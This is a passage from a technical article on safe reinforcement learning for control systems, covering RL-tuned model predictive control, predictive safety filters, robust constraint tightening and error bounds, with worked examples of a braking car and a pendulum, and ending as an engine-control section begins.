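To see one update, keep the original stage cost and a terminal cost of $2x^2$, and let RL tune only the model coefficient $a$, which starts at 1.2. A one-step plan has

$$Q_a(x,u) = x^2 + 2u^2 + 2(ax+u)^2.$$

From $x=1$, the MPC applies $u=-0.6$ and predicts a next state of 0.6 and a total cost of 2.44, but the plant goes to 0.4. The measured step cost of 1.72 plus the predicted cost of 0.39 from the new state is 2.11, so $\delta$ is −0.33. The derivative of $Q_a$ with respect to $a$ is $4x(ax+u)=2.4$, so with $\alpha=0.01$ the update lowers $a$ to 1.192. Further updates move $a$ towards 1, where $\delta$ is zero.

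RL recovers the true model here because it has only one parameter to change. In a linear example with several parameters by Gros and Zanon, the control improved but the model coefficients did not converge to the real ones. An engineer who treats the coefficients of an RL-tuned model as physical values may therefore be misled.

A good fit to $Q^\star$ does not guarantee a good policy, so developers may prefer a policy gradient, which adjusts the MPC's input directly. This requires the derivative of the plan itself. The optimality conditions form a system of equations $\xi_\theta(y^\star)=0$, and differentiating it gives

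$$\frac{\partial \xi_\theta}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy^\star}{d\theta} = -\frac{\partial \xi_\theta}{\partial \theta}.$$

In the one-step example, the condition is $4u+4(ax+u)=0$, so $du/da=-x/2$. In a larger problem, a typical solver has already factorised the matrix on the left, so the extra calculation takes little computation. The derivative can jump where a constraint is about to become active, but interior-point solvers smooth out the jump. The algorithm then multiplies the derivative of the first input by a critic's estimate of how cost changes with that input, as in DDPG.

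Developers can avoid these derivatives by treating the MPC as part of the plant and its parameters as the agent's actions. This works with any solver, but the agent has to learn from samples what the derivatives would have provided.

In simulations of an industrial evaporator, the tuned MPC cut costs by about 7% compared with a careful initial tuning, mostly by breaking a product-quality limit less often. When learning started from a naive tuning, the parameters had not converged after 100,000 samples.

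Gros and Zanon replace the hard state limits with finite penalties because RL cannot learn from infinite ones. In their linear example, the state often broke its lower limit early on, and the MPC learned from the resulting penalties to keep the state away from it. Breaking a limit during learning may be acceptable when only product quality is at stake, but it isn't acceptable for an engine's 200 bar pressure limit.

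### Restricting the updates

Gros and Zanon preserve stability by requiring the stage cost to increase with distance from the target:

$$\ell_\theta(x,u) \ge \alpha(\|x-\bar x\|).$$

Without discounting and with a suitable terminal cost, the MPC's optimal cost can then serve as a Lyapunov function. The compensating cost $0.12x^2-0.8xu+2u^2$ passes this test because it is positive unless $x$ and $u$ are both zero, while the cost for the worse model fails because of its $-5x^2$ term.

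A plant's real running cost may also fail the test, because the operating point with the lowest cost at one instant need not be the target. Gros and Zanon therefore add a learned cost on the initial state. The MPC cannot change its initial state, so this term does not affect the plan, but it lets $Q_\theta$ match the real costs while the stage cost stays positive.

This proves stability only for the model of the plant. *Stability-Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using MPC* (2021) gives the conditions on the parameters that keep the MPC stable, including bounds on the stage and terminal costs. Its formal result also requires an exact model. With a robust MPC, the real plant converges to a set around the target.

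Zanon and Gros (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, work out the robust version for a linear model with bounded errors. They replace the free RL update with a constrained one:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_\theta \quad & \psi(\theta) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & H \succ 0, \quad P \succ 0, \\
& M w \le m \quad \text{for every recorded error } w .
\end{aligned}
$$

$\psi$ is the usual learning objective. The matrices $H$ and $P$ define the stage and terminal costs, and $\succ 0$ means that the cost is positive for every non-zero argument. The inequality $Mw\le m$ describes the set of model errors that the MPC allows for. The update may reshape this set but may not exclude any error already seen. If the car's speed has differed from the prediction by up to 0.05 m/s in a step, RL cannot reduce the allowance to 0.03 m/s, even if the smaller margin would save fuel.

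Checking every past measurement would become slow, so Zanon and Gros keep only the outermost errors, which are the corners of the smallest convex set containing all the errors. This works only while the model's matrices stay fixed. If RL changes them, the algorithm has to recalculate every error from the original measurements.

A new setting can also leave the MPC with no solution from the plant's current state. The algorithm can reject such an update, try a smaller step, or include feasibility as another constraint. Once the new MPC has a solution, recursive feasibility guarantees one at each later step, as long as the errors stay within the set.

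Random noise added to the MPC's output for exploration could push the plant past a limit. Zanon and Gros instead add a random term to the MPC's cost function, so the resulting input is unusual but still satisfies the constraints. This may bias the policy gradient.

No finite number of measurements can guarantee that the next error will fall inside the set. When an error falls outside, the algorithm enlarges the set at once, but the guarantee does not hold at that moment, and the MPC may have to relax its limits to find a plan. Zanon and Gros show that the probability of any violation is at most the probability that the set is incomplete, but this second probability is hard to calculate. *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes* (2022) instead uses data to estimate which MPC parameters are safe, so that learning can avoid the others.

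Designers can avoid most of these difficulties by letting RL change only the cost. *Regret Analysis of Learning-Based MPC with Partially-Unknown Cost Function* (2021) proves, for a linear plant with bounded disturbances, that the MPC remains feasible and satisfies its constraints for any value of the learned cost parameter. The MPC requires the first predicted state to lie in an invariant set with a margin for the disturbance, and this requirement does not depend on the cost. For an engine, RL could then adjust the balance between fuel use and smooth running without requiring a new safety argument for peak pressure.

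A network that changes the weights at every step can destabilise the plant even if each setting is stable by itself, because each setting has its own Lyapunov function. Infrequent updates reduce this risk because the plant can settle in between. Gros and Zanon also describe a batch version, in which the plant runs on the old parameters while RL learns new ones, so engineers can verify the new MPC before they install it. This fits aviation's ban on learning in service much better than continuous tuning does.

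### What to tell the agent when the filter overrules it

A filter leaves the MPC unchanged and lets RL train the policy freely, but it complicates the training data. Suppose the car is 1.9 m/s above its target speed and 0.1 m/s below the limit. To stay within the limit despite a disturbance of 0.5 m/s², the filter must cap the commanded acceleration at 0.5 m/s². If the agent proposes 2 m/s² and the filter applies 0.5 m/s², the designer must decide which of the two the replay buffer should record.

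If the training data record the proposed action, the filter is effectively part of the plant that the agent learns to control. The data are consistent, but every proposal above 0.5 has the same result, so the critic's estimates do not push the actor towards gentler ones. This is harmless while the filter remains in place.

If the buffer records the applied action, 0.5, the critic learns the effect of that action correctly but gets no data on the proposed action, 2. It may then overestimate the value of 2, in which case the actor will keep proposing 2. Policy-gradient methods that assume the recorded action came from the policy also get a biased gradient.

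Developers can also record the proposed action and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. This teaches the agent to stay within the limits by itself, but too large a penalty makes it needlessly cautious.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that no penalty is necessary in an ideal case. It treats the filter as part of the plant and gives the agent the reward that results from the applied action. The agent never leaves the safe set during training, and any RL algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges here. A policy that is optimal with the filter in place performs as well as the best safe policy, because the filter passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. The agent therefore has exactly the choices that a safe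 policy would have.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The filter is perfect. It intervenes only when an action could take the plant out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever.
- Every training run starts in that set.
- The plant, the reward and the filter do not change over time, and the reward is bounded.
- The same filter remains in place after training.

A real MPC filter does not meet the first assumption, because its finite horizon, small terminal set and tightened constraints make it reject some safe actions. If the filter is otherwise sound, the plant stays safe, but the best policy the filter allows may be worse than the best safe policy. A filter that reuses its previous plan may also respond differently to the same state and action, which conflicts with the third assumption. Deep RL with neural networks has no general convergence guarantee even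 without a filter. In experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, Oh and colleagues nevertheless saw no violations during training, and final performance was at least as good as without a filter.

The result does not cover a policy trained without the filter. Such a policy may keep proposing unsafe actions, and the plant can chatter as the filter repeatedly overrides them. Designers should therefore train with the filter they intend to deploy. Reiter and colleagues object that a designer who already has a robust MPC good enough to act as the filter might do better to tune that MPC directly. Tuning leaves fewer parts to verify, but a filter allows a much more flexible policy, and they consider the choice debatable.

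### Whether to remove the filter after training

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, filter the agent's actions only during training. Their filter uses a control barrier function $h$, which is non-negative in safe states, like the barrier certificates described earlier. It checks one condition at the current state instead of planning ahead like an MPC. For a robot with position $q$ and commanded velocity $v$, the condition is

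$$\nabla h(q)^\top v \ge -\alpha h(q),$$

so the robot may approach an obstacle only at a speed that falls with the remaining distance. If the proposed velocity breaks the condition, a short formula gives the nearest velocity that satisfies it. The agent also pays a penalty for breaking the condition and for differing from the corrected velocity.

They tested the policies in 1,000 random simulated environments, in which a robot had to reach a goal without hitting anything:

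| Used in training | Success with the filter in operation | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

An agent that trains with a filter and no penalty learns to rely on the filter. The penalty accounts for most of the improvement in the last column, and the 0.8-point advantage from adding the filter could be due to chance. The filter helped more when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the motion. The success rate was then 91.7% with both and 87.6% with the penalty alone.

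They argue for removing the filter because a humanoid robot has little computing time to spare and noisy estimates of its position can make a run-time filter unreliable. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran it without a filter. It avoided obstacles even when its commands would have taken it into them, and it climbed stairs with 0.3 m steps, where a policy trained without their method stumbled.

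The table strongly supports keeping the filter in a safety-critical machine. Removing it from the best policy raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. The mathematical result in *CBF-RL* covers motion under a safe controller such as the filter, and it does not apply to the network alone. Without the filter, the developer would have to certify the policy directly, with the difficulties described earlier.

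*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad, 2025) proposes a compromise for a simulated flexible aircraft wing. An MPC limits the agent's actions during training, and a filter that needs much less computation replaces it in operation. The filter interpolates between actions that the MPC has already certified, using a bound on how sharply the system's behaviour can change from one state to the next. This avoids solving an optimisation problem in flight, but the guarantee covers only states close to those in training. A gust could push the wing outside that region, so the aircraft would still need a way to detect this and a backup controller to take over.

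## Building the MPC safety layer so that its guarantee holds

A predictive safety filter protects the plant only if every plan leaves room for the model's worst error and ends in a state from which the plant can stay safe. Choosing where plans may end is mostly design work, but bounding the error requires evidence, much of which has to come from data.

### A car approaching an obstacle

A car is 20 m from an obstacle and moving towards it at 5 m/s. Its controller acts once a second and can brake at up to 1 m/s². With $d$ as the distance, $v$ as the speed and $u$ as the commanded acceleration,

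$$d_{k+1} = d_k - v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + u_k, \qquad d_k \ge 0 .$$

The agent commands an acceleration of +1 m/s². One second later the car would be moving at 6 m/s with 15 m left, and it would need 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 m to stop even under full braking, so the filter must reject the command. Holding 5 m/s is just acceptable, because the car would also have 15 m left after one second and would need 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 m to stop under full braking. The filter returns 0, the safe command closest to the agent's.

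Behind that answer is a complete plan:

| Seconds from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 20 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Speed (m/s) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Command (m/s²) | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | – |

### Why a plan now means a plan later

A second later the filter needs a new plan. The old one is still valid but one step too short. If it ends with the car stationary, the filter can add the missing step by keeping the car where it is.

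The general proof of recursive feasibility works the same way. It needs a terminal set $S_f$ inside the constraints and a backup controller $\kappa$ that respects the input limits and keeps the state in $S_f$. For the car, $S_f$ contains every state with zero speed and $d \ge 0$, and $\kappa$ commands zero acceleration.

1. Suppose the problem has a solution at time $k$. Its inputs $u_{0|k}, \dots, u_{N-1|k}$ take the model through $x_{1|k}, x_{2|k}, \dots$ to a final state $x_{N|k}$ in $S_f$.
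2. The controller applies $u_{0|k}$. If the model is exact, the plant arrives at $x_{1|k}$.
3. At time $k+1$, drop the input already used and add one from the backup controller at the end: $u_{1|k}, \dots, u_{N-1|k}, \kappa(x_{N|k})$.
4. The states up to $x_{N|k}$ satisfy the constraints because they did so in the old plan. The added input respects its limits, and the state it leads to is again in $S_f$.
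5. The shifted plan is therefore a valid solution at time $k+1$, and the same argument applies at every later step.

The shifted plan only has to exist as an option, and the solver can choose a different one. The argument also holds only if the first problem is solvable, so the controller must take over in a state from which some plan satisfies all the constraints.

The terminal set affects how much freedom the policy has. With a four-step horizon, the car could not stop from 5 m/s within the plan, so the filter's optimisation problem would have no solution even with a kilometre of free road. The designer can lengthen the horizon, which makes each problem slower to solve, or enlarge the terminal set. For this car a larger set is easy to find. At whole-number speeds, full braking is safe from any state with $d \ge v(v+1)/2$ and keeps the car in that set, so a one-step horizon would be enough.

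Nobody is likely to find such a formula for a turbocharged engine, so the engine's terminal set will be small. Schoellig and colleagues point out that planning still extends the region from which the plant can be kept safe.

### The filter as an algorithm

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, give the filter in a form that tolerates a less demanding terminal set. When the policy proposes an input $u_{\mathcal L}$, the filter solves

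$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_{0|k},\dots,u_{N-1|k}} \quad & \|u_{\mathcal L} - u_{0|k}\| \\
\text{subject to} \quad & x_{0|k} = x_k, \qquad x_{i+1|k} = \hat f(x_{i|k}, u_{i|k}), \\
& g(x_{i|k}, u_{i|k}) \le 0, \qquad (x_{i|k}, u_{i|k}) \in Z_c, \\
& x_{N|k} \in S_f .
\end{aligned}
$$

$Z_c$ is the region of states and inputs in which the designer trusts the model. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

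1. Try to solve the problem with the full horizon $N$. If this works, record the time as $\bar k$ and apply the first input.
2. If it fails and fewer than $N$ steps have passed since $\bar k$, solve the problem with the shorter horizon $N-(k-\bar k)$ and apply the first input of that solution.
3. If $N$ steps have passed, the plant has reached the terminal set. Apply the backup controller.

Wabersich and Zeilinger need the shorter horizon because they require only that the backup controller never breaks a limit when started in $S_f$, not that the plant remains in $S_f$. The extra step in the proof above may therefore be unavailable, but the rest of the old plan still leads to safety.

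Their test plant, a simulated pendulum, shows why this is convenient. Its angle, measured from hanging straight down, must stay between −60 and 185 degrees. The terminal set covers angles within 30 degrees of the bottom and speeds up to 30 degrees a second, and the backup controller applies no torque. A pendulum released at 30 degrees leaves the set because it swings through the bottom at well over 30 degrees a second, but it never comes near 60 degrees, which is all the algorithm needs.

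### Why the plant may stay safe and never settle

Recursive feasibility keeps the plant within its limits, but stability takes another condition. Ordinary MPC obtains it from its cost function. Let $J^\star(x_k)$ be the cost of the best plan at time $k$. The shifted plan saves the stage cost of the step just completed and adds one step at the end, so with an exact model

$$J^\star(x_{k+1}) \le J^\star(x_k) - \ell(x_k,u_k) + \Big[\ell\big(x_N,\kappa(x_N)\big) + \bar V\big(\hat f(x_N,\kappa(x_N))\big) - \bar V(x_N)\Big],$$

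where $x_N$ is short for $x_{N|k}$. The designer chooses the terminal cost $\bar V$ so that the bracket is never positive. In other words, each step under the backup controller must lower $\bar V$ by at least the stage cost of that step. This is why the optimal cost can serve as a Lyapunov function when the stage cost grows with the distance from the target, as Gros and Zanon require.

This argument fails for a safety filter, whose cost measures only how far the applied input is from the proposed one. That cost is zero whenever the policy's command is safe, whatever state the plant is in. For example, if an agent on an open road alternates between +1 and −1 m/s², the filter will pass every command and the car will keep lurching indefinitely. Wabersich and Zeilinger note that their filter only has to keep the system safe and may not control it well.

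Designers can add a constraint to the filter that requires a Lyapunov function to fall at every step, an option that Schoellig and colleagues also mention. This greatly restricts the policy. With $V = x^2$ for the car that should hold 28 m/s, the filter would block any command that moved the speed away from 28 m/s, including a short burst to overtake a lorry. It seems better to leave stability to the policy and to testing if unsteady running is merely unpleasant, but oscillation that can damage the plant needs either this constraint or its own limit.

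### When the plant does not follow the model

Step 2 of the proof assumed that the plant reaches the state the model predicted. Suppose the car's brakes deliver only 90% of the commanded deceleration. The filter holds 5 m/s as before, which leaves 15 m. Full braking then slows the car by 0.9 m/s each second, so it covers 5 + 4.1 + 3.2 + 2.3 + 1.4 + 0.5 = 16.5 m and overshoots by 1.5 m.

Replanning cannot prevent this, because the car is already braking as hard as it can. After one second of braking, it is 10 m from the obstacle and moving at 4.1 m/s. Under the model, it needs 10.5 m to stop, so the filter's optimization problem no longer has a solution.

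A filter that allows for the loss must brake earlier. With weak brakes, the car needs $6v - 13.5$ metres to stop from a speed $v$ near 5 m/s. It will have 15 m left after the first step, so $v$ must then be at most 4.75 m/s. To lose 0.25 m/s with brakes that deliver 90% of the commanded braking, the filter must command about 0.28 m/s² in that step. The original filter commanded none.

For most plants the worst case is less obvious than weak brakes, so designers bound the error that can arise in one step and tighten the constraints to allow for accumulated errors. For the car that holds its speed on hills, a disturbance of at most 0.5 m/s² can change the speed by up to 0.05 m/s in a step of 0.1 s. If nothing corrected these errors, they could add up to 2.5 m/s over a five-second plan. The speed limit is only 2 m/s above the target, so the plan would have to end below the target speed.

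In reality the controller does correct them. Suppose it adds $-0.5$ times the deviation from the planned speed to the planned input. Each deviation then shrinks by 5% a step, and after $i$ steps the total is at most

$$0.05\,(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^{\,i-1}) = 1 - 0.95^{\,i}\ \text{m/s},$$

which never exceeds 1 m/s. The band of this width around the planned trajectory is called a tube, and the actual speed stays inside it whatever the hills do. The plan has to keep the whole tube below the speed limit. It must also reserve 0.5 m/s² of acceleration and braking for the corrections, so the planned input can range only from −2.5 to 1.5 m/s² instead of from −3 to 2.

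Tightening also repairs the proof. After one step, the car's speed may differ from the prediction by up to 0.05 m/s. If the car continues with the old plan plus corrections, the deviation is at most $0.05 \times 0.95^{\,i}$ after $i$ more steps. The new plan reaches each future moment in one fewer step, so its limit for that moment is looser than the old plan's by exactly $0.05 \times 0.95^{\,i}$. The corrected old plan therefore satisfies the new limits. To keep the full horizon, the terminal set must also be invariant under the backup controller despite the disturbance.

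Wabersich and Zeilinger apply the same idea to nonlinear plants. They shrink every limit $i$ steps ahead by the fraction

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}},$$

where $\sqrt\rho$ plays the part of 0.95 and $\epsilon$ allows for the error of a single step. They prove that for any positive $\epsilon$ there is some model error small enough for the filter to tolerate. The correcting controller only has to exist for the proof. The software never runs it, since replanning does its work.

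The allowance can become large. In the pendulum example, $\rho$ is 0.99, $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and the horizon is 20 steps. The limits at the end of the plan are therefore 38% stricter than the real ones, which lowers the upper limit from 185 degrees to 114.

An error bound that varies with the state and input makes the filter less conservative than a constant bound. If the designer of the braking car treated the 10% loss as an error of up to 0.1 m/s in any step, whether or not the car was braking, the filter would have to command 0.35 m/s² instead of 0.28 m/s². Wabersich and Zeilinger use a varying bound, and their filter accepts only plans that stay in regions where the possible error is small.

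If the error exceeds the bound anyway, the filter may have no solution. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation problem that replaces the hard limits with penalties. The lowest possible penalty is zero wherever the original filter works and positive elsewhere. Applying the solution drives this penalty towards zero, which brings the plant back to the region where the original filter works. For the car at 10 m and 4.1 m/s, such a problem would return full braking and a predicted overshoot of 0.5 m, so the car would still hit the obstacle. The method is more useful when the plant can tolerate exceeding a limit, as when a turbine can withstand an excessive exhaust temperature for a few seconds.

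### Where the error bound comes from

The simplest source of a bound is physical knowledge. For example, a brake supplier may guarantee at least 90% of the nominal force over a range of temperatures and wear. Such a bound needs little data beyond the tests that confirm it, but it covers only the effects that somebody thought of, and the supplier's tolerance probably leaves out the effect of a wet road.

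If physics gives the form of the equations but not the coefficients, engineers can estimate the coefficients by regression. Schoellig and colleagues describe how to turn the remaining uncertainty into a bound for a linear plant. If the true matrices differ from the estimated ones by $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$, the total error in one step is

$$\tilde w_k = \Delta_A x_k + \Delta_B u_k + w_k ,$$

and the limits on $x_k$, $u_k$ and $w_k$ determine how large it can be.

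Regression can need very little data. The pendulum's model had nine polynomial terms for each of its two state variables, and the agent learned to swing the pendulum up within eight attempts, about 30 seconds of motion, without breaking any limits. The same learning method broke limits when it ran without the filter. However, gravity acts on a pendulum through a sine, which no polynomial matches exactly, and the error band did not include this mismatch because it reflected only uncertainty about the coefficients. Wabersich and Zeilinger also chose how much to tighten the constraints by trial in random simulations. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work well with a roughly correct bound, which is encouraging but weaker than what the theorem guarantees.

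A Gaussian process does not need the form of the equations, but the engineer has to choose a kernel, a function that determines how similar the plant's behaviour should be in neighbouring states. The model's error band is narrow near the data and wide elsewhere. The band is guaranteed only if the true dynamics are as smooth as the kernel implies and the engineer has a numerical limit on their complexity. Schoellig and colleagues used a model to learn a hilly road profile from measurements with a gap in the middle. With unsuitable kernel settings, the predictions in the gap were wrong and the error band was too narrow to reveal the error.

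The computing time for fitting a Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of samples, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long. The band covers a single step, and common methods for extending it over a whole plan use approximations that can invalidate the guarantee.

Neural networks handle large data sets and many state variables better. An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately to predict the same plant, and disagreement among their predictions indicates where data are scarce. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) computes a tube for each network and accepts a plan only if all the tubes satisfy the constraints. The method needs recorded data from a safe controller to start. Agents trained this way violated the constraints much less often than agents trained with constrained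 RL, but reached zero violations only with a rough physical model.

One difficulty is that an optimiser looks for any plan that passes, and may find one that passes only because the networks are wrong. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, add a constraint against this. For a single state variable, their filter requires

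$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{disagreement}}^2} \ge \xi$$

throughout the tube, where $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the predicted random variation of the plant and $\sigma_{\text{disagreement}}$ is the spread between the networks' predictions. Where this holds, they assume that the average prediction has no bias and that the networks do not underestimate the noise. They also need limits on how sharply the dynamics change. Under these assumptions they prove that the tube contains every state the plant can reach, and under two more that the filter's problem always has a solution.

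The assumption of no bias is strong. With a threshold $\xi$ of 0.9, the networks may still differ by a third of the noise's standard deviation, and the tube does not account for that difference. The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. If all the training data come from dry roads and the networks receive no measurement of wetness, they will agree on a braking distance that is too short for a wet road.

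Frauenknecht and colleagues first tested the tube on a simulated cart and pole, assuming that they knew the necessary constants, and it contained all 100,000 simulated trajectories. They then trained agents on a pendulum, the cart and pole, and a drone with twelve state variables, using a simplified filter without the formal guarantee. This filter led to fewer violations than the filter of Gronauer and colleagues, most clearly on the cart and the drone. They name these simplifications and the long time needed to solve the filter's optimization problem as the main limitations, and they have not yet tried the filter on hardware.

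| Source of the bound | What has to be true | Data needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tolerances | The list of effects is complete and the tolerances hold for the plant's whole life | Little, mainly confirmation tests | An omitted effect, such as a wet road |
| Regression with known equations | The equations have the right form | Little to moderate; seconds of motion for the pendulum | A missing term biases every estimate |
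| Gaussian process | The kernel suits the plant, and a limit on the plant's complexity is known | Samples throughout the region used; fitting time grows with their cube | An error band that is too narrow between samples |
| Ensemble of networks | The networks disagree wherever they are wrong | Large data sets, starting with data from a safe controller | All the networks share the same mistake |

### Why part of the data demand returns

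With a safety layer, the developer does not have to show by testing that the learned policy is safe, but does have to show that the model error stays within its bound. Showing this by testing alone takes at least as long as testing the whole controller for safety.

Estimating the worst error takes far more data than estimating the average. Suppose the braking force varies from stop to stop with a standard deviation of 5%. After 100 stops, an engineer knows the average force to within about 1%. But if the force was at least 90% of nominal in all 100 stops, the zero-failure bound shows only that fewer than 3% of stops fall below 90%.

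Counting individual control steps doesn't reduce the testing time needed. A controller with steps of 0.1 s records 36,000 prediction errors an hour, or 3 million in 83 hours. If none exceeds the bound, and if the errors are independent, the test shows with 95% confidence that fewer than one step in a million has an error above the bound. That still allows an excessive error every 28 hours. Showing that the rate is as low as the generator engine's $1.25\times10^{-7}$ an hour would again take 24 million hours. The errors aren't independent either, since a wet road or a worn injector affects thousands of steps in a row.

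A bound that varies with the state also needs data from all the relevant states. Ten values for each of eight state variables and two inputs make 10 billion combinations. Engineers can avoid most of this data collection by using a physics model where it is accurate and learning only the remainder. If the unexplained part of the braking force depends only on temperature and wetness, ten values of each make 100 combinations.

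The error bound is nevertheless easier to support with evidence than the safety of a neural network policy. Engineers can measure prediction errors in ordinary operation, without bringing the plant near a limit. An error above the bound need not cause an accident, because it may occur far from any limit or push the plant in a harmless direction. Physical arguments can rule out large prediction errors, but no comparable argument rules out a strange output from a policy. The measurements also remain useful after retraining, provided the new policy stays in the region they cover. The filter can enforce this condition through $Z_c$.

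### Filters that are learned or computed in advance

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, use RL to learn the filter as well, to avoid needing a model. They start from the predictive filter for a linear plant, which is a quadratic program (an optimisation problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints). They keep its form but use RL to set the numbers in the constraints, with penalties for breaking limits and for changing the proposed input unnecessarily. The filter runs a fixed number of solver iterations, typically ten, so its computing time is predictable.

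They tested it on a simulated cart and pole whose controller received increasing amounts of noise. The figures below are for the task of keeping the cart and pole at a fixed position:

| Filter | Steps that broke a limit, noise level 5 | Steps that broke a limit, noise level 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 85.3% |
| Predictive filter with a linear model | 0% | Solver found no solution |
| Ordinary neural network trained by RL | 7.4% | 9.6% |
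| Learned quadratic program | 0% | 0% |

The learned filter also needed only about 1/36 as many arithmetic operations per step as the predictive one. The comparison somewhat favors the learned filter, because the predictive filter used a linear model of a nonlinear plant and had no constraint tightening. The predictive filter's failure at high noise is stronger evidence against leaving out the error bound than against predictive filters in general.

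"Verifiable" means that a developer can compute a certificate after training. The calculation searches for the safe state and proposed input that would take the plant furthest outside the safe set. If the plant stays inside even in this worst case, the set is invariant. But the calculation uses the matrices $A$ and $B$ of a linear plant, so the proof requires a model even though training did not. The certificate also assumes that the solver reaches the exact optimum, which it may not reach in ten iterations, and the search skips any state for which the learned program has no solution. Yin and colleagues' filter is fast and performs well in simulation, but they report no computed certificate for their test plants.

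Another approach is to compute the set of safe states before the plant enters service. The filter then looks only one step ahead and, among the inputs that keep the next state in the set, chooses the one closest to the proposed input. For the braking car, the set is easy to compute because it contains every state in which the distance is at least the stopping distance. For larger plants, computing the exact set becomes impractical, as with the Hamilton-Jacobi method described earlier. A stored set is also valid only for the model and limits used to compute it. If the brakes wear, engineers have to recompute the set, while an online filter needs only one updated value.

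*Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) reduces online computation by training an approximation of the recovery method that Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed in 2021. It proves that the safe set remains input-to-state stable despite approximation errors, so a plant that leaves the set returns to a neighbourhood of it. This is weaker than a guarantee that the plant never leaves. The tests covered a linear example and simulated miniature race cars.

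### What caution costs

Every allowance for error reduces performance. With perfect brakes, the car needs 15 m to stop from 5 m/s. A filter that allows for a 10% loss of braking force has to keep 16.5 m free. If the same fixed bound must also cover an icy road on which the brakes deliver half their force, the filter has to keep 27.5 m free even on dry roads, 83% more than with perfect brakes. A bound that changes with the measured road condition avoids most of this extra distance, but safety then depends on the measurement.

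How the filter intervenes also affects performance. Model predictive shielding, a simpler relative of the predictive filter, simulates a fixed backup controller and switches to it if the proposed action would lead to a state from which the backup cannot recover. In the braking example, it would apply full braking in response to the request for +1 m/s², although holding the speed was safe. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) measures the resulting loss as recovery regret, the expected difference in return between the backup's action and the best available one.

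Their own method keeps the same safety test but searches for the recovery action with the highest expected return. A robot can then steer around an obstacle instead of stopping in front of it. On 13 simulated tasks, the trained agents triggered the shield 76% less often than under ordinary shielding and earned 29% higher returns. Recovery regret falls exponentially as the planner looks further ahead, but computation rises exponentially. The safety proof also assumes an exact model.

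These savings came from better recovery actions, with no change to the safety test. The neural network filter of Frauenknecht and colleagues intervened more often than the one by Gronauer and colleagues, yet agents trained with it earned about the same returns as agents trained without a filter. A designer whose filter seems too cautious should therefore look at how it intervenes before loosening the error bound.

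## Training and testing on engines

Learning controllers are hard to use on engines because one bad injection can damage the hardware and engineers may not know the safe limits until they have measured them. Bedei, Koch and colleagues (2025) describe both problems in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control* and call RL on real combustion engines exceedingly rare. They cite two earlier cases. In one, the agent adjusted only the fuel injection, within a range so narrow that it needed no safety mechanism. In the other, the agent controlled a diesel engine's boost pressure with a safety shield, but it could choose only from discrete actions.

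### Load and pressure rise rate

Engineers usually express an engine's load as its indicated mean effective pressure (IMEP), which is the work that the gas does on the piston in one cycle divided by the volume that the piston sweeps:

$$\text{IMEP} = \frac{1}{V_H}\oint p\,dV .$$

Here $p$ is the pressure in the cylinder, $V$ its volume and $V_H$ the swept volume. A half-litre cylinder at an IMEP of 3 bar does 150 joules of work per cycle. A four-stroke engine at 1,500 revolutions a minute completes 12.5 cycles a second, so this cylinder delivers about 1.9 kW before friction losses.

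The pressure rise rate is the steepest increase in cylinder pressure during a cycle, measured in bar per degree of crankshaft rotation. A high rate strains the engine and makes it noisy, even if the peak pressure is acceptable. Bedei, Koch and colleagues set a limit of 5 bar per degree. At 1,500 revolutions a minute, the crankshaft turns nine degrees in a millisecond, so the limit equals 45 bar per millisecond. The controllers in this section set the injections once per cycle. If the pressure rises too fast, they can only adjust the injections for the next cycle, 80 milliseconds later.

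The safe settings also depend on things the engine may not measure. Sarkar, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Decision Making for Combustion Phasing Control in Multi-Fuel CI Engines*, study an engine that burns fuels with different cetane numbers (a measure of how readily a fuel ignites). The controller sets the injection timing and the power of a glow plug that helps ignition. Too much glow plug power makes an easily ignited fuel burn too early, which can push the pressure rise rate past its safe limit.

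Two fuels can produce the same timing error but need different corrections, so a policy that sees only the current error and its latest change cannot be optimal for both. Sarkar and colleagues add a network that estimates the fuel's cetane number from recent cycles, and they train the policy on this imperfect estimate. They tested the controller only on a statistical model fitted to engine data, where the average timing error stayed below 0.25 degrees at the setting used in training.

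### A hybrid controller on a hydrogen-diesel engine

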